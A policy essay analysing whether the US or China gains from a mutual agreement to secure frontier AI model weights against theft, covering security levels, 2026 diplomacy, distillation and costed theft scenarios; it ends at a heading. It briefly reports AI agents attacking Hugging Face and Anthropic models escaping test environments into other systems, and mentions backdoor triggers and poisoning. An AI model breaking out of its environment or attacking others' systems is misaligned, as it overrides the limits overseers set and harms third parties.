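# Whether the AI leader or the laggard gains from mutual hardening of model weights

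## Weights, theft and the case that the laggard loses

Under mutual hardening of model weights, two rival states each protect the most advanced AI models on their own territory from theft. The purpose is to keep the models away from non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal gangs and individuals. The main case is the United States and China, whose officials began to discuss the danger in 2026.

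Defences that keep terrorists from stealing model weights also work against spies. This makes an agreement between two states to secure their models look lopsided if one is ahead and the other has been stealing some of its progress. The leader gives up little, while the laggard, meaning only the state close behind, gives up a way of catching up. In 2026 the leader is the United States and the laggard is China. Whether China would refuse such a deal depends first on what a thief gets by stealing weights.

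### What a thief gets

To train a model, a developer has it predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text and other data, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, after each mistake to make its predictions slightly better. When training ends, the weights contain everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

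Someone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to develop it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Producing it takes many thousands of specialised chips, months of running time and many failed experiments. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

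Someone who steals a model's weights avoids having to train the model, but still needs chips to run it, and a great many to serve it to millions of people. The thief also can't learn from the weights how to build the next model, because the training code, the data and the staff's experience are kept elsewhere. The stolen model becomes outdated as newer ones come out.

A terrorist group and a rival state would want the weights for different reasons. A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and ban customers. A terrorist group with the weights can run the model unmonitored and cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A state with its own AI companies would save money and months of development by using them.

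### How labs harden weights

Hardening means improving the security of model weights so that fewer kinds of attacker can steal them. A lab can start by reducing the number of people who can copy the weights. If five hundred employees can, an attacker could steal a password from any of them, or bribe or threaten them. Theft is much harder if only twenty can and two of them must approve any copy.

The lab can also isolate the network by keeping the weights on machines with no outside connection or, where the model has to answer customers, by tightly capping how much data may leave. Answers are much smaller than the weights, so the cap can let them through while slowing theft. If a thief can use one megabyte a second of the allowance, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to leak out, which gives the defenders time to notice. Protected hardware keeps the weights encrypted on disk and decrypts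 them only inside the processor, for software that the lab has approved, so a thief who steals the disk can't use them. The lab also vets staff before hiring them and monitors them afterwards.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out a scale of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to an attacker whom a lab at that level should be able to stop.

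| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
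| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Most measures against skilled criminals also hinder spies, because the two use mostly the same routes. Either can log in with a stolen password, for example. A lab that prevents employees from copying weights onto a laptop hinders those who would sell to a foreign ministry as well as those who would sell to a gang.

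A state can also hoard software flaws that nobody else knows about, tamper with equipment before delivery, or place an employee in a company and wait for years. Security at SL3 makes all this harder but doesn't rule it out. So an agreement to reach SL3 would shut out most gangs but leave the rival's best spies a difficult way in, while an agreement to reach SL5 would shut out nearly everyone. How much the laggard gives up depends heavily on which level the two governments have in mind.

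### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead differ, partly because they measure different things. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", though he granted that they had a very advanced industry (The Star, *Bessent to CNBC*). A month later David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found a smaller gap, with Chinese models catching up so fast in quality that they had largely erased the American advantage. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported both estimates just after the release of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that matched models like Opus 4.8, from the American lab Anthropic, at carrying out tasks by itself.

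China appears to be further behind in chips than in published models. Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data that a competitive frontier model needs. On 20 November Bessent said China's attempt to build its own chips was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending export restrictions at the time and had a reason to make them sound effective. A country can match its rival's published models on tests and still be far behind in the means to build and run the next ones.

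All of these comparisons also miss models that nobody outside the lab can test. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thought it "quite possible" that Chinese labs privately had very good systems. American labs had unreleased models too. In June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Public estimates are least accurate for unreleased models, which are the ones a spy would most want.

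How much China could have gained from theft depends on which estimate is right. If Sacks was right, a stolen copy would have saved China roughly six to nine months, the time it needed to build an equally good model itself. If Stanford's figures are more accurate, there was less to steal. The estimates for models date from June, and half a year is a long time in this field, but none of these people put China ahead.

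### The talks of 2026

Keeping AI models from non-state actors became a subject of US–China diplomacy on 14 May 2026, during President Donald Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in The Star). The immediate worry was Mythos, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious software flaws and prompted banks to rush repairs to their systems. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt the financial system, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

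In the same interview, Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were. He called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance". The United States would settle on its own best practices and values, he said, and then "roll those out to the world".

The May announcement doesn't make clear whether the protocol is meant to stop terrorists from obtaining a model or only from exploiting one, and nobody has clarified this in public. Lawder described the aim as preventing exploitation, for which it may be enough to screen customers and block dangerous requests. Those measures wouldn't hinder a foreign spy much, whereas securing the weights, which a lab must do to keep terrorists from obtaining a model, would.

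Four months later the protocol was apparently still to come. On Sunday 20 September Bessent met China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, and afterwards told CNBC that he hoped to begin discussing protocols that would give the two sides a common understanding of the main risks. He named runaway AI agents, non-state actors, and non-state actors in cyberspace, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong report by now財經. Runaway agents had not appeared in the reports from May. They were in the news because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the attack.

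Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it within their regular trade consultations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments announced the results. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two measures using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News as *China and the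 US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole.

Bessent gave the fullest account of what Washington wanted from the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The report does not list securing weights among the aims. China's public summary of the dialogue omitted even the items Bessent named, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust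 could hold back even those.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent reported the most concrete result on his return, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. More than a week later, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

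It is uncertain whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, Gilad Abiri still described it as set for that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网). There appears to be no public report of a separate session, but one may have gone unreported, or the governments may count the Shenzhen talks as the session. The two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

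Neither the United States nor China is known to have agreed in 2026 to anything that obliges it to secure model weights. The May protocol came closest, but neither government is known to have published a text.

### The argument and the reply

If the two governments did try to write such an obligation, there is a simple argument that they would fail:

1. Hardening that stops terrorists also stops the rival's spies.
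2. The leader has little to steal from the laggard.
3. The laggard relies on stealing from the leader.
4. A state refuses a deal that costs it more than it gains.

So the laggard refuses.

As the argument stands, its conclusion does not follow. The fourth premise requires that the laggard give up more than it gains, but the first three show only that it gives up more than the leader does. The argument also needs the premise that the laggard gains little from keeping terrorists away from advanced models.

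It helps to write out the laggard's side of the account. Let *S* be the value of the thefts it gives up and *C* the cost of securing its own weights. Let *P* be the value of having its own secrets safer from the leader's spies, and *T* the value to it of the fall in terrorist danger that the agreement brings about. The laggard comes out ahead if

*T* + *P* > *S* + *C*.

*P* is small if the leader has little to steal, and *S* is large if the laggard relies on stealing. Neither premise bears on *T*.

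The reply to the argument is that *T* is large, because both states fear terrorists with an advanced model more than they value anything they could steal from each other. A criminal gang with a stolen American model could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones, and an engineered disease would spread in both countries. If *T* is bigger than *S* and *C* together, the laggard should sign even though the leader gives up less.

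There is some evidence for the fear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than a hundred experts, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A thief who holds the weights can strip out such safeguards. But failing to rule out that the models would help is much weaker evidence than showing that they would. Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, but the attackers include groups with links to states, and a pact between states about terrorists is poorly suited to stopping them.

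The reply is also often made without enough care about what *T* measures. *T* is the change that the agreement makes, so a government can fear terrorists more than anything else and still gain almost nothing from a deal that barely alters their chances. *T* shrinks, for instance, if terrorists can download a model nearly as good because its developer has published the weights. Likewise, *S* should include only thefts that would have succeeded without an agreement, and the leader is free to harden its own weights whether or not the laggard signs.

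The premises are shakier than the numbered list suggests. The claim that hardening stops spies as well as terrorists is close to true at SL5 but only partly true at SL3. The claim that the leader has little to steal is hard to reconcile with Stamos's suspicion about unreleased Chinese models. "Relies on" is a strong phrase for the laggard's use of stolen weights, since the laggard also has its own engineers and can train on the answers of American models without stealing any file, a practice known as distillation. The premise about refusing bad deals is nearly a truism if gains and losses mean only what happens to the state itself, but it is a much stronger assumption if a state also counts its rival's relative gains as losses. Bessent's remarks in May suggest that Washington, at least, does count them.

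Bessent's remarks still fit poorly with the argument's conclusion that the state behind will stay away. By his account, China wanted to talk about guardrails because it was behind. But he is hardly a neutral witness to Chinese motives, and agreeing to talk is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to lock up weights. The reply most lacks evidence from Beijing. In the reports of the 2026 talks, Bessent is the one who brings up non-state actors, in May and again in September. In its September statements, China referred to AI's risks and benefits in general and did not mention terrorists.

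## What an agreement adds to security each state would build alone

In a mutual hardening agreement, a state can promise to secure its own weights, to stop stealing its rival's, or to help its rival secure theirs. A treaty could contain any one of these without the others, and what the laggard loses depends on which promises it makes.

### Three promises

Securing weights takes money and time, mostly from the labs. They have to buy protected hardware and vet their staff, and research slows down if two people must approve every copy of the weights that a researcher needs for an experiment. Outsiders can check only some of this work. An inspector could confirm that a data centre has guards and the right hardware, but would have to learn how its defences work to judge whether they would stop the best spies. No lab would want to explain its defences to someone sent by the government it is defending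 against. Auditors from a neutral country might solve part of this problem.

A promise not to steal takes almost no effort to carry out. A state gives up only what it would otherwise have stolen, so the laggard gives up more than the leader. This promise is also the hardest to check, because a skilled theft leaves no trace, and when a lab discovers one, the government behind it can blame criminals. According to the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a 2015 pledge against commercial cyber-espionage depended on the thief's intent, which neither side trusts the other to judge.

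If the leader's labs know more about defending weights, the leader would usually be the one helping its rival. It would have to share methods that its own labs rely on, and it would be shutting its own spies out of the rival's labs. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that even a channel for talking to China about AI would probably "involve intellectual property theft". The state receiving the help can see whether it arrived, but not whether the helper kept back its best methods or planted a flaw. The helper can't easily see whether the other side's labs use what it gave them.

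A milder kind of help is to repair software that labs in both countries run. Kimmel asked seven former US officials to rate twelve topics for an AI dialogue with China. They gave better than even odds of a productive discussion to only two, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is very small and drawn from one diplomat's contacts, but all seven had taken part in talks with China, and they were more pessimistic than the AI safety experts Kimmel also asked.

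### What China keeps by refusing

The United States can harden its labs without anyone's consent, so an agreement would cost China only the thefts that American hardening alone would not stop. Those who argue that the laggard would refuse assume that American labs would otherwise stay as easy to steal from as they are today.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese spies have a 30% chance of stealing a leading American model next year at today's level of security. The United States would cut this to 10% by itself, or to 5% under an agreement to harden model weights. Signing then lowers China's chance of stealing the model by five percentage points, because the United States would have removed the other twenty anyway. The agreement would make no difference to China's chance if the United States would reach 5% by itself, and would lower it by the full twenty-five points if the United States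 would otherwise do nothing.

The laggard also gives up less by promising not to steal as the leader hardens. If China kept such a promise, its chance of stealing the weights would fall to zero, a drop of thirty percentage points at today's security but only ten once the Americans have hardened by themselves.

So *S*, the value of the thefts the laggard gives up, could be anywhere from zero to large, depending on how good American security is now and whether the United States would make the next improvements without an agreement with Beijing.

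### How well American labs guard their weights

American labs can probably keep out most criminals, but not a capable, determined state. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to stop criminals and terrorist groups, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's 2026 policy revision did not lower any existing protections, but it turned some, including protection against routine state spying (SL4), into recommendations for the whole industry. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still puts such recommendations in a separate section.

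In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the company's new protections against insiders but objected that it plans to do less than it recommends. He argued that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep everyone safe, a company that does less is presumably not doing enough. Anthropic's defence is partly that it can't do more alone. An unofficial summary of its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security agencies.

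Some outsiders were much harsher about the labs in general. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, quotes an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that called the leading labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Gladstone described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and Arnold takes from its report that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to model weights. The $20,000 figure is for sabotage, which is easier than stealing a terabyte of data unnoticed, and the report came out before Anthropic's new standard. Arnold is still right that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while new models arrive every few months.

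The US government requires little of the labs. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but that process is also voluntary, and no single agency is clearly in charge, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

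On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The list does not include preventing the theft of weights. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

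Mascellino also mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems. These cases show that a lab can be wrong about how well it has sealed off a network. They don't show that a thief could have taken the weights, which may well have been somewhere safer.

### Whether better security would wait for Beijing

American labs will probably spend too little on security unless someone makes them spend more. If a terrorist group used a stolen model to attack banks in ten countries, the lab would lose customers and face lawsuits, but other people would suffer most of the damage. A lab that counts only its own losses will buy less protection than the public would want. It also has American competitors who may be only weeks behind, and any security measure that slows its research helps them.

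Anthropic makes a version of this argument. GovAI reports that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause development when it can't put the required protections in place in time. A treaty that forced every lab to spend on security at the same time could remove the risk of falling behind.

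But an ordinary American law could do the same for every American lab without China's involvement. A treaty adds something only if Americans also fear that Chinese labs will overtake them while they build defences. Trump appears to have a similar fear. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He might object less to a rule that slowed Chinese labs just as much.

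A rough calculation suggests that fear of slowing research is often a poor reason to wait for an agreement. Suppose that strict security slowed American research by a tenth. Over a year, the United States would lose a little over a month of its lead, which Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, puts at eight months. If one theft wiped out all eight, strict security would save as much of the lead as it used up if it cut the yearly chance of such a theft by fifteen percentage points. The real threshold is higher, because a thief gets one model and not the ability to build the next. If a theft cut the lead by four months, security would have to lower the chance by thirty points, which is a large reduction. The case for hardening alone is therefore good if the danger of theft is high and weaker if it is low, though a low danger also means that China has little to lose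 by signing an agreement.

The American government also has its own motive to keep spies out. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the American lead depends on protecting models that labs have not yet released, which China could use to strengthen its armed forces and economy. They think companies can't do this alone and that Washington must help. Their argument doesn't depend on a Chinese promise. If China refused to make one, that would probably strengthen their argument, because American officials would take the refusal as a sign that China meant to keep stealing.

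The US government has already shown that it will act alone, even when doing so hurts an American company. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government restricted foreign access to it and to the more capable Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but still allows only approved American users to use Mythos 5, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, says one reason for the controls was a suspicion that people in China could use the models to attack American infrastructure. Export controls don't prevent theft, so this is only indirect evidence about hardening. Still, it makes it hard to believe that the US would leave the weights exposed just because China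 had refused an agreement.

Specialists in AI security also look mainly to their own governments and companies. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. The paper also calls for public money for protections that companies can't justify commercially. None of the ten top priorities needs a rival's consent. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells security services to AI labs, which may make them keener on spending but gives them no obvious reason to play down treaties.

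The evidence suggests that American labs' security depends partly on an agreement. The labs have not built most of the security that would shut out Chinese spies, and no rule makes them build it, so an agreement could bring it forward. But the labs lack money, legal pressure and time, and Washington can supply the first two by itself. If an agreement brought SL4 forward from 2030 to 2028, for example, China would give up two years of easier theft, which is much less than permanent access. It would give up even less under an agreement to reach only SL3, because Anthropic, at least, already aims for about that level.

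### What the United States can get only by agreement

The main thing an agreement could add for the United States, as the leader, is better security around Chinese weights. The United States can't harden a Chinese lab itself, so it has to persuade China to do it.

The security of Chinese weights matters because terrorists can steal from whichever lab is least secure. In a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026), Scott Singer expects Chinese models soon to match the capabilities that alarmed American officials, and to be just as dangerous in the wrong hands. Until recently, a Chinese promise to guard model weights would have meant little, because Chinese companies published the weights of most of their models. But MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users. Once a lab stops publishing a dangerous model, the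 lab's security determines whether terrorists can get it.

MacCarthy says that Chinese leaders fear American attacks on their networks, much as American officials fear Chinese ones. Chinese leaders therefore have their own reasons to protect a model that could help an attacker from theft, and the United States should count as a gain only the security that China would not have built without an agreement.

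An agreement could also include a Chinese promise not to steal American model weights. But the United States couldn't check whether China was keeping that promise, so it would need the same security as it would without one.

China has a better bargaining position than the original argument suggests, because it controls how well its own labs guard their models and could ask for something in return for guarding them better. Threatening to refuse an agreement would give it little leverage, since it can't do much to stop American labs from hardening their weights.

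### What the talks should aim at

American analysts disagree about how much to ask of China. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks an effective safety agreement would have to limit what both countries do, and that China won't accept one yet. He argues that China still believes it can catch up and will refuse anything that would stop it, and that even if it signed, nobody could verify its compliance. He would limit any dialogue to safety and tighten chip export controls to widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects that China would then want an agreement that put even modest limits on American models, and would comply for fear that the Americans would catch it cheating.

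McGuire is writing about limits on AI capabilities, which are a bigger demand than hardening. Of the three promises, his approach implies a binding, verifiable commitment by each state to secure its own weights, and probably a promise not to steal. His pessimism applies much more to the promise not to steal. China can guard its own weights and still try to catch up, but it would lose one way of catching up if it stopped stealing. A wider American lead would make theft harder to give up, since a stolen American model would then save China eighteen months instead of eight. McGuire's plan might therefore make China more willing to negotiate, but also lead it to demand more in return for a promise not to steal, which is the promise the United States would most like to have.

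Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes that the United States and China set up a way to manage crises and agree on red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying these should cover "model theft" and "third-party/non-state actor use", as well as cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. A red line against model theft is a promise not to steal, so the burden would fall mostly on China, and the United States would struggle to verify compliance. A red line about non-state actors might also require each state to secure its own weights, depending on the wording.

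The form of Triolo's proposal may suit Beijing better than its content. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Chinese experts want reciprocity and jointly agreed red lines, and reject frameworks defined by the United States alone. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes Triolo's disagreement with McGuire over whether chip controls help the talks. The United States could offer China looser controls in return for a promise not to steal.

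MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, reject that kind of trade and think both McGuire and Triolo expect too much. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and share what they know about testing models and reducing risks, without negotiating. Their list of topics includes ways to "harden attack surfaces", the points where an attacker could get in. This is a weak form of the promise to help. Each state would secure its own weights for its own reasons, without waiting for the other, an approach Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

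Others also propose modest talks. Singer would begin with how to test models for extreme risks. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* favours voluntary norms and warns against binding commitments. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body where the two governments would agree on definitions, tell each other about incidents and review them. None of these steps amounts to any of the three promises, but a government that learned of a theft by terrorists could use an incident channel to warn the other.

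The two governments are closest to this modest position. Their September statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them only to the dialogue and the incident channel. China could do both, and attend every meeting that MacCarthy and Schonander propose, without giving up any attempt to steal American weights. The imbalance between leader and laggard therefore gives China no reason to avoid such talks. It would become an obstacle if the United States asked for a promise not to steal, or if American labs delayed hardening until China signed.

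## What the laggard loses when stolen weights are out of reach

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading American model. Yet the argument that China would refuse to stop stealing American weights assumes that theft is one of its main ways of catching up.

### The public record of thefts

Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, testified to a US congressional commission on 30 April 2026. In his testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, he described smuggled chips, recruited researchers and American complaints about distillation, but named no case of stolen weights.

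Other AI secrets have leaked. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lohn also mentions a leak of Anthropic's software code in spring 2026. Nobody has said publicly that either case involved model weights.

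When Americans accuse China of stealing AI, they often mean distillation. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has said that this kind of theft explains part of the rapid progress of Chinese models, according to Just Security. Distillation copies a model's answers without taking its weights. China could therefore keep a promise never to steal weights and still do most of what Americans accuse it of.

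The lack of confirmed cases doesn't prove that no thefts have happened. In 2011 Alperovitch, then at the security company McAfee, wrote that most companies whose secrets had been stolen rarely found out. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, call his wider claim about the extent of the problem "staggering", and McAfee had an interest in making it because it sold protection against intruders. But he was surely right that many thefts go unnoticed, and a lab that noticed one might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers. Gladstone's suggestion that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to American weights could be true, but nobody has confirmed it.

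Another piece of evidence is that Chinese models, according to Lohn, have tended to be about half a year behind. If Chinese companies had regularly been given the weights of the best American models, they would probably have stayed closer. This doesn't rule out theft by an intelligence service that keeps a model for its own use.

### What China can get without the weights

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI.

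The agencies said the companies hid what they were doing by opening fraudulent accounts, spreading their requests over many of them, and going through resellers who strip out customer information. Some asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, because American developers usually hide that reasoning and it makes good training material. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also reports the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training left out the cost of data it had acquired this way. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but didn't claim it had ordered them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

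Distillation can be quick. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and before the end of the month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training on the model's answers. It can also require little data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found this case among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. An earlier Reuters review, AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had also trained systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

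When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts replied that it was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, saying it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

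Nobody in this dispute has published a figure for how much of China's progress came from distillation. The US official says China caught up mostly by training on American models' answers, while the two insiders give its own engineers more of the credit. Neither side credits stolen weights, so whichever is right, hardening American weights would not block China's main way of catching up.

Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it works only on models the distiller can query. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. American companies are also taking countermeasures. Lohn says the leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product. The three agencies suggested that companies quietly alter the answers they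 give to suspected distillers.

If defences against distillation work, stolen weights will become more valuable to China. Someone with a model's weights can query it as often as they like without being banned, see its hidden reasoning, and be sure that nobody is tampering with the answers. So if the United States shut down distillation first, China would want more in return for promising not to steal weights.

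China can also recruit AI researchers. Lohn says it has attracted some through programmes such as Thousand Talents and pressured others to come. Someone who has trained a leading model brings experience that isn't recorded in any file. Hardening makes it difficult for such a person to take a copy of the weights, but doesn't stop them from leaving.

According to Lohn, Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted American chips. A company can use chips to train its next model as well as to run its current one, so chips help it catch up for longer than any one set of weights would. Chips are also what China would most lack if it did steal a model.

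### How much a stolen model would add

Because China has these other routes, a stolen model is worth only what it adds to them. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese labs will match the best American model six months after it is finished. If Chinese spies copy the American model the day it is finished and Chinese engineers get it running the same day, China has six months with a better model than it could have built. After that, its own model is just as good, and the stolen one adds nothing.

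The theft could therefore be worth six months at most. A real theft would be worth less, because spies need time to reach the weights and get them out slowly enough to avoid notice. Engineers then have to make the model work on different machines, and they would also want to check it for traps. Lohn points out that researchers have used only 250 documents to plant hidden triggers in models, and that China's leaders worry about what a foreign developer could hide in a model. If these steps took two months, China would have four months' use of the stolen model.

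If China stole each American model and had it running two months after the Americans finished it, China would stay two months behind instead of six for as long as the thefts continued. This four-month gain wouldn't grow with each theft, because each stolen model would replace the one before.

Now take the invented odds from the discussion of American security, in which China's chance of stealing a leading model next year is 30% today. It falls to 10% if the United States hardens alone and to 5% under an agreement. The thefts that China gives up by signing are then worth roughly

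*S* = *q* × *m* × *b*,

where *q* is the fall in its chance of success that the agreement causes, *m* is the number of months for which it would have had the better model, and *b* is the benefit of each month. With *q* at five percentage points and *m* at four months, China gives up an average of 0.2 months, or about six days, of using a better model. If the Americans would do nothing without an agreement, *q* is twenty-five points and China gives up a month. If China promised not to steal at all, and American security stayed as it is today, it would give up about five weeks.

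These numbers don't measure *b*, which depends partly on chips. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. A country with a tenth as many suitable chips could run only a tenth as many copies, and any chips running the stolen model would be unavailable for its own models and experiments. China also couldn't easily sell access to a stolen American model, since users might recognise it. It would therefore lose much of the commercial benefit, unless engineers disguised the model by retraining it or used it only to train other models.

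A thief saves money as well as time, but less than the original training run cost. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, citing estimates by Epoch AI, says the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of about four each year as chips and methods improve. At that rate, a model that cost a billion dollars to train would cost about $500 million to match six months later. China would save that money only if it cancelled its own attempt to match the model, and its engineers would then miss the practice they need to build the next model.

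A thief can't learn from the weights which data the developer threw away, which experiments failed, or how the engineers kept thousands of chips working together for months. Lohn makes the same point about the machines that print advanced chips, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and take decades of experience to keep running. But he also warns that companies are writing down more of what their staff know so that AI systems can use it, which lets spies steal more of it.

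A stolen training method might well help China for longer than a stolen model, since China could use the method on every later model. The method would also be easier to steal, because the weights take up a terabyte while a researcher can explain a method in a page or a conversation. An agreement that covered only weights would leave training methods less protected than the weights, and spies who could no longer reach the weights would probably go after the methods instead.

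### The cost of running a stolen model

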